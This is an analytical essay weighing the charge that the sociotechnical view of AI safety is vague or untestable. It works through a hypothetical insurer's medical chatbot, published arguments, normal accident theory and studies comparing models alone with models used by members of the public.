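# Objections that the sociotechnical view of AI safety is vague or unusable

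## What the sociotechnical view of AI safety claims, and the three complaints against it

According to the sociotechnical view of AI safety, looking at a model alone cannot settle whether an AI system is safe, because safety also depends on the people who use the system, the organisation that runs it and the rules they work under. The view has supporters in universities, AI companies and governments. Its critics find it vague, useless to engineers, or a distraction from dangers that people could otherwise fix. The disagreement affects what companies test before a release and whom regulators hold responsible afterwards.

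In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a health insurer puts a chatbot on its website to answer members' medical questions. A man types that he has had heartburn since lunch and asks what to take. He leaves out the ache in his left arm because he does not think it matters. The chatbot suggests an antacid, which is a reasonable answer to the question he asked, and he goes to bed.

A model-level account of the chatbot's safety covers the trained model, tested or changed apart from any particular deployment. Engineers would ask the model a few thousand medical questions, have doctors mark the answers, count the dangerous ones and retrain the model where it did badly. The antacid answer would probably pass. A stricter marker might fault the model for not asking about other symptoms, and retraining could correct that.

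A system-level account covers the model and its software, users, operators, organisation and rules. Here the investigator would ask whether members understand which symptoms to mention, whether a nurse reads any of the conversations, whether the insurer saves money when members stay away from hospital, and who finds out when a member is harmed.

Two terms from safety engineering help to distinguish the accounts. A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system consider unacceptable, in this case the death of a member whose heart attack goes untreated. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under unfavourable conditions. The hazard here is that a member with emergency symptoms believes he can wait, and nobody who could correct him knows. Usually the pain is heartburn and no loss occurs. The same model, with the same test scores, would create this hazard less often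 at an insurer whose nurses read the conversations and phoned members back.

### The term and its origin

A sociotechnical system is technology together with the people, organisations and rules that make it work, treated as one system. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, Chen and Metcalf (2024) claim that nobody can explain how a technology turns out without examining technology and society together. They distinguish this from the truism that each affects the other. They present sociotechnical analysis as a complement to technical analysis, because somebody still has to check that the code works.

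Chen and Metcalf's medical example, summarised from a 2020 study by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, is Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning program that Duke University Hospital used to help staff catch sepsis, which is often deadly and hard to diagnose. Elish and Watkins found that the program's success depended partly on nurses and other staff who adapted their work to it and repaired the disruption it caused. The designers had thought hard about physicians' diagnostic skill but had not considered that nurses and technicians would do most of the work of dealing with the program and interpreting its output. This is good evidence that the program needed those people at that hospital, but a case study cannot show how much of the benefit came from them and how much from the model.

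The term "sociotechnical" comes from research on British coal mining. After the Second World War, the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a research and consulting body in London, studied pits where new machinery had failed to raise output as planned. Chen and Metcalf describe the client as a mine owner, but the state owned the industry by then. Eric Trist, one of the institute's founders, recalled in a passage reproduced on the blog Eight to Late that men were leaving for factory jobs and that absenteeism among the rest averaged 20%. Miners had previously worked in small, stable teams that each dug their own coal and were paid by weight. The machines needed many men at once, which broke up the teams. The researchers concluded that restoring output required understanding the machinery and the miners' social arrangements as a single unit. The design methods that grew out of this work later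 ran into problems of their own.

### How the idea reached AI

Computer scientists had been writing mathematical definitions of fairness that a model could satisfy through its inputs and outputs alone. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, an influential early statement of the sociotechnical view in machine learning, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) called this a category error because fairness belongs to institutions such as courts and labour markets, not to the tools inside them.

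Their clearest example is a score that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. A vendor can guarantee that, with certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some figure. But the score goes to a judge, who chooses between release, bail and detention. If she follows the score only some of the time, the thresholds applied in practice differ from those the guarantee assumes. If she overrides it more readily in some types of case than in others, the guarantee may not hold at all.

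Selbst and colleagues name five traps of this kind: framing (leaving out part of the system in which fairness has to hold), portability (moving a tool into a setting it does not fit), formalism (treating a mathematical definition as the whole of a contested idea), the ripple effect (missing how a tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it) and solutionism (overlooking that the best answer may not involve technology). In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) applied these traps to AI safety research, whose central fear they identified as extinction.

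Two years later, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson brought the argument to a much wider audience with *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), published in *Science*. Lazar is a philosopher, and Nelson had been acting director of the White House science office. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that "only a sociotechnical approach" could truly limit the dangers.

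Lazar also helped to organise a workshop at Stanford on 16 and 17 November 2023, which brought AI safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes talks by people from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Hugging Face and universities. Some of the work was concrete. For example, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented a project in which a representative sample of 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a language model and could propose new ones. A model tuned on the public's rules performed as well as one tuned on the developer's rules and showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

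The word "sociotechnical" was already common in policy by May 2024, when Chen and Metcalf suggested that it might be "among the most misunderstood in AI policy". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had called AI systems "inherently socio-technical". Other officials used the term without defining it, or defined it as the interaction between technology and society, which Chen and Metcalf consider accurate but banal. They add that some technologists have arguably used it to dismiss social difficulties as somebody else's job, which is the opposite of its purpose. They want it to mean an empirical method for observing how technologies operate in context.

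### Why the dispute does not split into two camps

People who worry about discrimination now and people who worry about extinction later do not fall neatly on opposite sides of the dispute over the sociotechnical view. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who takes the risk of human extinction seriously, told fellow safety researchers in a December 2023 talk that safety "is not purely a technical problem".

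In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) gave economic reasons. Keeping a human in the loop is slow, and it will look slower when the alternative takes milliseconds and an organisation's own deliberations take weeks. Reducing the risk of extinction benefits everyone, so no single company has enough incentive to fund it. He also described a "ditch of danger", in which better alignment with what users want makes a system useful enough to deploy well before anyone understands it or has grounds to trust it. He said AI ethics researchers had relevant expertise that his own community barely understood. He later co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), which puts superintelligence and fairness in the same research programme.

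At the Stanford workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT drew a social conclusion from a formal argument in technical AI safety. He and Simon Zhuang had shown that if someone cares about several independent things but can give an optimising system only some of them as its goal, then under mild assumptions the system eventually sacrifices the rest, until that person is arbitrarily badly off. The same mathematics applies to several people who each care about one thing. It implies that the system harms the people its designers ignore, as well as denying them its benefits. Some in the audience doubted that real systems meet the assumption of independence, and without it the conclusion may not follow.

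The view has wide support, but its supporters do not all mean the same thing by it. Krueger's social factors are competition and incentives across an industry, while those in the courtroom example are one judge and her habits. Two researchers can therefore agree that safety is sociotechnical and then examine entirely different things. This is roughly what the critics object to.

### The complaint that the claim cannot fail

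Chen and Metcalf write that a technology's real-world safety is "always a product of technical design and broader societal forces". The objection is that no observation seems to count against this claim. A supporter can attribute any harm from the insurer's chatbot to its setting and any success to capable staff. Capable staff did explain the success of Sepsis Watch at Duke, but had it failed, a supporter could have blamed the designers for neglecting the nurses. Even if engineers remove a danger by retraining the model and change nothing else, a determined supporter can count this as social, because the engineers are people in an organisation. Chen and Metcalf partly accept that last step. They grant that a system in the laboratory is already sociotechnical, but keep the line between laboratory and deployment because it is useful for policy.

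Other sentences in the literature have the same form. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that "any technological system is inherently political", and Lazar's notice of the Stanford workshop refers to "the broader societal systems of which AI is always a part". A statement that fits every possible result gives no reason to expect one over another.

Supporters can reply that these sentences are definitions, or reminders of where to look, and that a definition does not have to be falsifiable (open to being shown false by evidence). That is reasonable, but a definition cannot support the conclusions that tend to follow it. When Lazar and Nelson say that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the dangers of advanced AI, they make a claim about what works. It could be wrong, and supporting it would take cases in which model-level work fell short and something else succeeded.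 The serious charge is that supporters defend their view as a definition nobody could deny, then base policy on a claim about what works, which needs evidence.

### The complaint that it tells an engineer nothing

Suppose the insurer's engineers fully accept the view and have six weeks until launch. Selbst and colleagues pass on the advice of the sociologist John Law, who wants designers to think about the human and technical parts of a system together: "we must be ready to handle heterogeneity in all its complexity". An engineer cannot turn that into a task, because it doesn't specify a component to change, a measurement to take or a result that would delay the launch. A model-level test leaves out a great deal, but it produces a number, and the team can agree beforehand on the number that would stop the release.

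Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that designing for every social contingency is impossible, and suggest drawing the boundary of the analysis around at least one technical element and at least one social one. This keeps the problem tractable but does not help much in choosing which elements to include. The chatbot has dozens of candidates, from members' knowledge of medicine to how the insurer pays its managers.

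Andrus and colleagues criticize their own tradition more bluntly. They write that awareness of the traps "does not provide the tools with which to anticipate or understand" the risks. They propose training graduate students somewhat as clinics train doctors and lawyers, through long contact with the people a technology affects. That might well produce better engineers in several years, but it would not help a team that has six weeks.

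One speaker at Stanford, Shalaleh Rismani, did propose a procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which finds hazards by asking how each control action in a system could become unsafe. Two assumptions behind STPA came up in the discussion: that the analysts have some control over the system, and that they already know which losses they care about. Both are harder to satisfy for a chatbot that takes almost any input and can produce almost any output.

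Part of this complaint may be about who receives the advice. Managers and regulators control staffing, incentives and whether the chatbot is built at all. A system-level finding that is useless to the engineer can still be what the insurer's chief medical officer needs, but then it should be addressed to her and include a recommendation for what she should do.

### The complaint that it spreads attention too thin

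According to Valenzuela and Harding's summary of one Stanford talk, "issues of alignment emerge in every aspect of our life and planet". The speaker, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, proposed scoring the alignment between any two entities from 0 to 1, at scales from large molecules to the biosphere. Even if this is useful as a description of the world, a safety team cannot work from a list that includes everything, because it has a fixed number of people and any hours they spend on a new topic are taken from an old one.

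Public officials have described AI safety nearly as broadly. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, quotes Kamala Harris, then US vice president, on the need to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and institutions. A federal advisory committee urged the US AI Safety Institute to approach safety as "an expansive field", according to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024). Each topic in that field may deserve work. But a single team could have owned, measured and reduced the hazard in the heartburn case within a few months, and the critics fear that, as the idea of safety widens, hazards like it will have to compete for attention with labour conditions, market concentration and energy use.

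Responsibility can become diluted in the same way. Chen and Metcalf consider it a strength that their approach holds developers, deployers and regulators all accountable for how a technology fits into society. But if the man with the aching arm dies, the developer can point to the insurer's staffing, the insurer to the regulator's approval, and the regulator to the developer's test results. Spreading accountability more widely helps only if someone also specifies what each party is responsible for.

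This worry is in slight tension with the charge that the claim cannot be proven wrong, since an empty claim should not affect anyone's budget. Critics can hold both views if the word "sociotechnical" influences mandates and funding without committing anyone to a particular claim. In that case, making the claim precise enough to be wrong would partly address both problems, because it would require specifying which hazard the claim is about.

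## Restating a sociotechnical claim so that it could turn out false

"AI safety is sociotechnical" can mean at least four things, and different evidence would count against each. A reader judging the claim should first find out which one the speaker means.

1. The surroundings reading: people and institutions surround every AI system.
2. The insufficiency reading: model-level evidence alone does not settle whether a deployment is safe.
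3. The variation reading: for a named class of harm, most of the variation comes from the deployment.
4. The denial reading: nobody can properly call a model safe or unsafe at all.

The surroundings reading could not turn out false, because a counterexample would have to be an AI system that nobody had built, paid for or switched on. It is therefore a truism, though it may still be worth repeating because people do forget truisms.

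The insufficiency reading can turn out to be false. Suppose forty insurers launched medical chatbots built on a dozen models, and the doctors' ratings of each model predicted the harm at each insurer so well that information about the nurses or the members would not have changed any decision. The reading would then be wrong about that kind of chatbot. It is already wrong in extreme cases, since software that can only sort photographs of cats can't help make a pathogen, no matter who runs it. Supporters therefore have to say which deployments they mean.

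The variation reading is a stronger claim than the insufficiency reading. Differences between settings might account for only a tenth of the variation in harm and still push one insurer over its limit, which would be enough for the insufficiency reading. To claim that most of the variation comes from the deployment, a supporter has to name the harm, the models and the deployments in advance, and she is wrong if the deployments account for half of the variation or less.

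The denial reading is less clear, because it could be a claim about the world or a rule for using the word "safe". The claim is false if one model does less harm than another in every setting where people use them. A rule can't be false, although this one might be a poor rule.

People who argue for the sociotechnical view often defend the surroundings reading but then conclude the variation reading or the denial reading. A typical argument starts from the premise that every chatbot has users, an operator and a regulator, infers that safety belongs to the whole system, and concludes that a test of the model reveals little about safety. Nobody would dispute the premise, but every airliner also has a crew, an operator and a regulator, and a cracked turbine blade is dangerous at any airline. Finding out how much a test of one component reveals takes measurement, which the premise doesn't provide.

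The 2021 version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, by Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz, makes a shorter jump of the same kind. It goes from the premise that all technology is political to the conclusion that making a system safe for everyone it affects requires deliberation and continuing public participation. Only comparing systems that had such participation with systems that did not could support that conclusion.

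### Two models in two settings

Invented numbers make the differences between the readings easier to see. Suppose the insurer can choose between two models. In setting X, nurses read the conversations and phone members back, while in setting Y nobody does. The figures count harmed members per 10,000 sessions.

| | Setting X | Setting Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 80 |
| Model B | 10 | 40 |
| Model B, changed case | 10 | 160 |

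In the first two rows, moving from X to Y quadruples the harm with either model. If the insurer will accept no more than 30 cases, both models are acceptable in X and neither is acceptable in Y. An engineer who knows only the model therefore cannot say whether the launch is safe, which supports the insufficiency reading.

The same rows support the variation reading. A standard calculation squares each rate's distance from the overall average, adds up the squares and divides the total among the sources of variation. Here it attributes 70% of the variation to the setting, 22% to the model and 8% to the particular pairing of the two. An insurer in setting Y that uses model A and can make only one change should hire the nurses, which would cut the harm from 80 to 20, rather than switch models, which would cut it to 40.

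But model B does half the harm of model A in both settings. An engineer can correctly call B the safer model without saying where the insurer will use it, so the denial reading is false for this pair of models.

If the third row replaces the second, B causes 160 cases in setting Y and the ranking reverses. Perhaps B writes longer and more reassuring answers, and any nurses present catch the mistakes. The safer model then depends on the setting, and an insurer in Y that relied on tests resembling X would pick the model that does twice the harm. This supports the insufficiency reading much more strongly, because the model-level evidence now leads to the wrong choice as well as leaving a question open.

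The reversal also gives the denial reading some support, but only for these two models. The table doesn't rule out a third model that causes 2 cases in X and 5 in Y, which would be safer than the other two in both places.

After the change, the setting accounts for 77% of the variation, up from 70%. The variation reading is therefore true in both cases, and the percentage changes little even though the right decision is reversed. A manager who knows only that most of the variation comes from the deployment can't tell whether to trust a ranking of models. She needs to ask whether the ranking holds in her own setting.

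One can just as easily invent numbers that would refute the variation reading. If A caused 20 and 25 cases and B caused 80 and 90, the choice of model would account for 98% of the variation. With a limit of 30 cases, the insurer could choose A without knowing which of the two settings it was in.

### A measured share

Real figures of this kind are rare. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 language models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. In the first, the model received only the question. The second added a short explanation by a clinician who knew the right answer, and the third added the same explanation with one distracting sentence. The other three added passages from the reference site Radiopaedia, which were found by a simple search, found by a multi-step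 search, or included up to the model's input limit. A radiologist had marked the wrong answers that could plausibly lead to serious harm if a doctor acted on them, which the researchers called high-risk errors.

The condition explained 45% of the variance in high-risk errors, and model family (Llama, Qwen and so on) explained 8%. The corresponding figures were 43% and 9% for accuracy, and 38% and 17% for confident answers that were both wrong and clinically risky. Wind and colleagues concluded that, within their evaluation, safety "emerged as a deployment-level property".

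This supports a weaker claim than the variation reading, because 45% is less than half. The comparison with family also understates how much the model matters. The models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (a rough measure of size), and a family can include both small and large ones. Differences between models in the same family are counted in the leftover 43%, along with chance variation. If most of that 43% reflects real differences between models, the model matters about as much as the condition.

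The choice of conditions matters even more. The average rate of high-risk errors was 2.6% with the clinician's explanation and 3.5% when the distracting sentence was added to it. In the other four conditions, it ranged from 9.6% to 12.0%. Wind and colleagues say a hospital could not deploy the clinician's explanation, because its author already knew the answer. Among the four conditions a hospital could use, the averages differ by only 2.4 percentage points. Models within a single family typically differed by more than that when they saw the question alone (the average standard deviation was 3.8 points). Without the two unrealistic conditions, the model would probably affect the error rate more than the condition would.

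Any such share depends on which models and conditions the researchers sampled. If the 34 models had been nearly identical, the condition would have looked decisive, and the model would have looked decisive if the six conditions had been nearly identical. The conditions also differed only in the text the model received. No doctor read the answers, so the result covers the model and its software but not the people, whom other experiments have studied directly.

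The study found something like the reversed ranking. When models used the multi-step search instead of the question alone, the rate of confident, risky errors fell in 14 of the 34 models and rose in 18. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since there were only 200 questions. The search raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 78.1%, but a hospital that adopted it for that reason could not assume that its own model had become safer.

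### What the published arguments support

Most published arguments establish the insufficiency reading. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that safety depends on context (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025). In one of their examples, a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. The robot behaves identically in both places, so its behaviour alone does not determine how much harm it does.

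Another of the workshop's examples fits poorly with the denial reading. One bad driver causes less harm than a fleet of self-driving vehicles that all choose unsafe actions because of a fault in their decision-making AI. The size of the fleet affects the amount of harm, but repairing the AI would remove the danger from every vehicle.

*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) adds evidence from 12 models, which tended to keep following a learned safety rule in situations where a new fact reversed which action was safe. A model's ordinary accuracy did not predict how often it made this mistake, so a buyer who relied on accuracy would have missed the problem. But the researchers found the problem by changing the text they gave to models, so a better model-level test closed part of the gap. They also warn that a model trained to distrust users' claims would score badly on their measure, and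 that accepting new facts more readily might make a model easier to manipulate.

The title of *AI safety is not a model property* suggests the denial reading. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay in March 2024 in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They write that people have to specify a context before they can "even meaningfully ask an AI safety question".

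Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that persuades someone to open a harmful link or attachment. The email might be an ordinary message about a project deadline. Only the linked page is malicious, and the model that writes the email has no access to it. To stop the model from writing phishing emails, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all, which would also block honest marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences should be placed where the attack arrives, in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

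This argument goes well beyond the surroundings reading because it depends on the premise that a request for a phishing email looks the same as a request for an honest one, which could be false. Researchers could collect real requests of both kinds and test whether anyone can tell them apart by wording alone. If a filter could, and still could after criminals learned about it, the argument would fail for phishing. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) formalizes the general point mathematically for cases where an attacker can copy everything a legitimate user would show the model.

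The essay's biological example depends on a premise that could go out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor say that instructions for making pathogens are already on the internet and that the hard part is the laboratory work. Whether models can help with that work needs to be checked again with each generation.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim less than their title suggests. They say their essay is mainly about misuse and applies "less strongly" to accidents and bias. They exclude overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where they say studying models makes sense. The insurer's chatbot gives medical advice, so the essay is not an argument against testing it. They also allow exceptions within misuse. They say a model should refuse to generate child sexual abuse material because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and they treat the output of memorised copyrighted text as the same kind of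 exception.

According to a footnote, they had originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception. A reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the subject consented, so the case fits their rule, and they changed the text. Their test, then, is whether the harm depends on a fact that the model cannot see, and a critic could use it to show that they had misapplied it.

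The same footnote also separates two questions that are combined in the title: where the relevant facts lie and where it makes sense to intervene. The answers can differ. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many developers reasonably make their models refuse all requests for nude images, because little is lost by refusing the harmless ones. Changing the model is therefore worthwhile even though the model cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

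Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied on 2 May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He argues that intervening directly on the model can sometimes improve safety and that other measures belong in the surrounding system, and he objects to blanket statements that exclude either. His reply refutes the denial reading but is compatible with the insufficiency reading, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that they do not consider work on models useless. The two sides still disagree about how often changing the model is the best use of effort. They could settle this for each hazard by comparing how much harm each measure prevents and what it costs.

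### Whether a definition can be tested

An argument from the meaning of "safety" is harder to check. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts. Dobbe draws on system safety, a branch of engineering associated with Nancy Leveson, which defines safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, procedures and environment. He argues that tests and retraining can make a model more reliable, but that reliability is a property of components. He concludes that "AI models cannot be safe in isolation" and that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms.

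The conclusion about isolated models follows from the definition of safety, so no experiment could overturn it. The International AI Safety Report instead defines safety as avoiding harmful outputs, use for nefarious purposes, and costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings. By that definition, one model can be safer than another. Dobbe and someone who accepts the report's definition could agree on every fact about a chatbot and still disagree about whether its model was safe.

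People can still compare definitions by asking which one leads them to overlook more. Dobbe objects that the report's definition of a "system", a model plus other components such as an interface and filters, leaves out the users. An investigator using that definition might never ask why the man with heartburn didn't mention his arm. With Dobbe's definition, the investigator might instead spend a month on the insurer's management structure when the model needed another week of training. We can find out which mistake is worse by counting how often each happens.

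Dobbe also makes claims that do not depend on his definition. He says high reliability is not enough for safety, because an accurate face-recognition system can work perfectly for someone who wants to persecute a minority. He adds that it is not necessary either, because aviation weather forecasts are often wrong but pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. One real case of each is enough to show that reliability does not guarantee safety and is not required for it. This supports the insufficiency reading, but it leaves open how often a system has one without the other.

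He partly answers that by saying, following Leveson, that reliability was a good stand-in for safety when most accidents involved a component failure, but no longer is. Accident records could support or refute this claim. If investigators still found a broken or malfunctioning part behind nearly every loss, improving the parts would remain a sensible way to improve safety.

The brief's most useful claim for a buyer is also testable. Dobbe suggests that for many safety-critical uses, organisations should avoid general-purpose AI and build simpler systems. The insurer could run a general-purpose chatbot and a simple symptom questionnaire side by side, with the same nurses, and count the emergencies that each missed. But if the questionnaire missed fewer at insurer after insurer, the reason would be a property of the technology that persisted across settings, which Dobbe's definition makes awkward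 to express.

### The same charge against normal accident theory

Safety researchers had a similar dispute long before the one about AI. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see, and tightly coupled, meaning trouble in one part quickly reaches the others. Perrow called these accidents normal, and his theory became known as normal accident theory.

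In *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, Silvast and Kelman (2013) concluded that it does not appear to be. A system that has run for decades without a normal accident might still have one tomorrow, so a good record never counts against the theory. Whether an event counts as a normal accident can also depend on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Both problems apply to AI. If the insurer's chatbot harms nobody for five years, a critic can say that the insurer has been lucky. If it does harm someone, the analyst can decide afterwards whether the nurses were part of the system.

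Some researchers offered US air traffic control and aircraft carriers as counterexamples to Perrow, because they considered these systems complex and tightly coupled, yet the systems had few accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) replied in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the systems are neither. Controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct mistakes, and in peacetime a carrier can delay or divert its planes. On this account, their good records are not counterexamples and seem to support Perrow.

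Anyone can check the sectors and the spacing without looking at the accident record, so it would be a little unfair to suspect Dulac and colleagues of calling any safe system loosely coupled. They also dispute part of that record, noting that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate. But they classified the systems after everyone knew how safe they were. Their reply would be far more convincing if someone had rated the coupling of fifty systems first and looked up their accidents afterwards.

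In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), Andrew Hopkins found the concepts in Perrow's normal accident theory so poorly defined that it was unclear which accidents the theory covered, but he also judged that in some crucial respects it "appears to be wrong". A theory can only be wrong if some part of it makes a definite claim, so Hopkins's criticism implies that at least part of Perrow's theory can be tested.

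One such part is Perrow's argument that attempts to make these systems safer add complexity and so make accidents more likely. In his example, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off in 1966 and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues accept his point about backup devices but say that he overlooked other measures, such as replacing a hazardous material or simplifying the design. Engineers can check whether those measures work, whatever they think of the theory as a whole.

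### How supporters reply

Supporters of the sociotechnical view can say that it is a method, which should be judged by what it finds rather than by whether it is true. This is a fair reply, and it fits Chen and Metcalf's wish for an empirical way of observing technologies in context. But judging a method by its findings means comparing them with something. Two teams could examine the chatbot before launch, only one of them using the sociotechnical method, and the insurer could later count how many of the real failures each had predicted. The insurer would also have to count false alarms, because a team that warns about everything will predict every failure. A procedure such as STPA, which produces a written list of hazards, makes that comparison easier.

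Anyone who makes this reply can no longer cite the sociotechnical view as evidence that the danger lies in the deployment, because adopting a method does not show where the danger lies.

Silvast and Kelman offer a related defence of Perrow's theory. They say engineers should learn it even if it is a truism, because society does not act as if it were true. The same defence applies to the surroundings reading. A reminder might have helped the designers of Sepsis Watch, who overlooked the nurses. Researchers could test whether reminders help by giving them to some design teams and not others.

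Another reply, which has some merit, is that "alignment", the term technical safety researchers favour, is no better defined. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* points out that research on value alignment assumes human preferences have a precise structure that a machine could learn, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds no consensus on what makes a research topic part of AI safety. But a critic who cannot define alignment may still be right that "sociotechnical" is vague. A good deal of alignment research also makes narrow claims that could turn out false, such as that a certain kind of training reduces a certain kind of answer. Supporters of the sociotechnical view would do better to make similarly testable claims than to complain that "alignment" is poorly defined.

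One reply is that "safety" is itself vague. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* compares the problem to the old puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap if someone removes one grain at a time. For the chatbot, the question would be how many harmed members per 10,000 sessions make it unsafe.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz describe three answers and connect each to a way of working on AI. Some philosophers hold that an exact boundary exists but nobody has found it, and some AI researchers accordingly try to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Others hold that no boundary exists because people's values differ and cannot all be measured on one scale, and their allies in technology defend the right to refuse a system altogether. Still others hold that the boundary is wherever a community agrees to put it, and Dobbe and his colleagues link this view to efforts to define fairness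 and produce equitable outcomes. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz think each approach is incomplete, and that developers have to settle what safety means by deliberating with the people a system affects and listening to those who object.

They are right that the insurer cannot determine by measurement whether 30 cases are acceptable. They are also right when harms differ in kind. If model B missed fewer heart attacks but sent more healthy people to hospital in ambulances, someone would have to decide how to weigh the two harms before anyone could use the counts to judge which model was safer.

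But once people have agreed what counts as harm, they can't settle by deliberation whether model B causes 40 cases in setting Y or 160. They have to find out. The claim that deliberation should be the goal of AI safety, as well as the procedure for ensuring it, is therefore too strong. If deliberation were the goal, an insurer could consult everyone, launch the chatbot and lose patients, and it would be unclear whether the insurer had failed. It makes more sense to deliberate first about which losses to count and what limit to set, and then count them.

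After these steps, the insurer's claim might read: "Over the next six months, among members who report chest or stomach pain, nurse follow-up will prevent more delayed emergencies per 10,000 sessions than replacing model A with model B." The insurer and its members decide how long a delay counts as harm. The analyst lists which offices will have nurses and which will not, and writes all of this down before anyone sees a result. If replacing the model prevents more delayed emergencies, the claim is false and the insurer should spend the money on the replacement.

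## Testing the claim: a model alone compared with the model in use

Testing the insurer's claim would require a trial that varied both the model and the staffing, but most published experiments vary only one thing. Some researchers compare a model alone with the same model used by people, which can show whether model-level evidence is enough to judge a deployment (the insufficiency reading). Others keep the set-up fixed and change the model. Their results matter for the claim that most of the variation in a named harm comes from the deployment (the variation reading).

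### Members of the public with medical chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the heartburn case, with 1,298 adults in the UK, and reported it in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a patient at home and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, chosen from a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider.

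Participants read a scenario as though the symptoms were their own, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions that informed their choice. Three groups each consulted a chatbot that ran on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), without knowing which. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

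The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, while people using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

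| | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model mentions one in conversation | Relevant conditions per participant's final answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control group | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

The middle column helps explain the gap. In roughly a quarter of cases, a condition that the model could have named from the full scenario never came up in the conversation. Participants often left out details, like the man who didn't mention his arm. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

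The rest of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants hardly improved on the models' suggestions. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

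This is strong evidence for the insufficiency reading for medical chatbots that advise the public. An insurer who knew only the 94.9% figure would have expected the chatbot to help members work out what was wrong with them, but the members would have done better with their usual sources.

Two more elaborate tests would not have revealed the problem to the insurer either. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while the people using it scored below 20%. The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to those of real participants. This simulation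 used only one model and one prompt, so a better one might have predicted more.

One model-level result should have given the insurer pause, though. Even when given the whole scenario, the models recommended the wrong level of care in 44% of cases, which is arguably reason enough to reject them for use with patients. The insufficiency reading therefore holds more firmly for approving a deployment than for refusing one.

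The study has limits that matter to a buyer. Participants earned £2.25 each for imagining an illness, and a frightened person in pain may type something quite different. It also measured judgements rather than injuries. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, and they consider it unclear whether newer models will help real users more or only widen the gap between how models perform in tests and in use.

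The results bear much less on the variation reading. The experiment contained only one realistic deployment, a person at home with a chat window, because no insurer could run a deployment in which the model receives a complete written case. Finding out how much the deployment matters would require a second realistic one, such as the same chat window with a nurse reading along.

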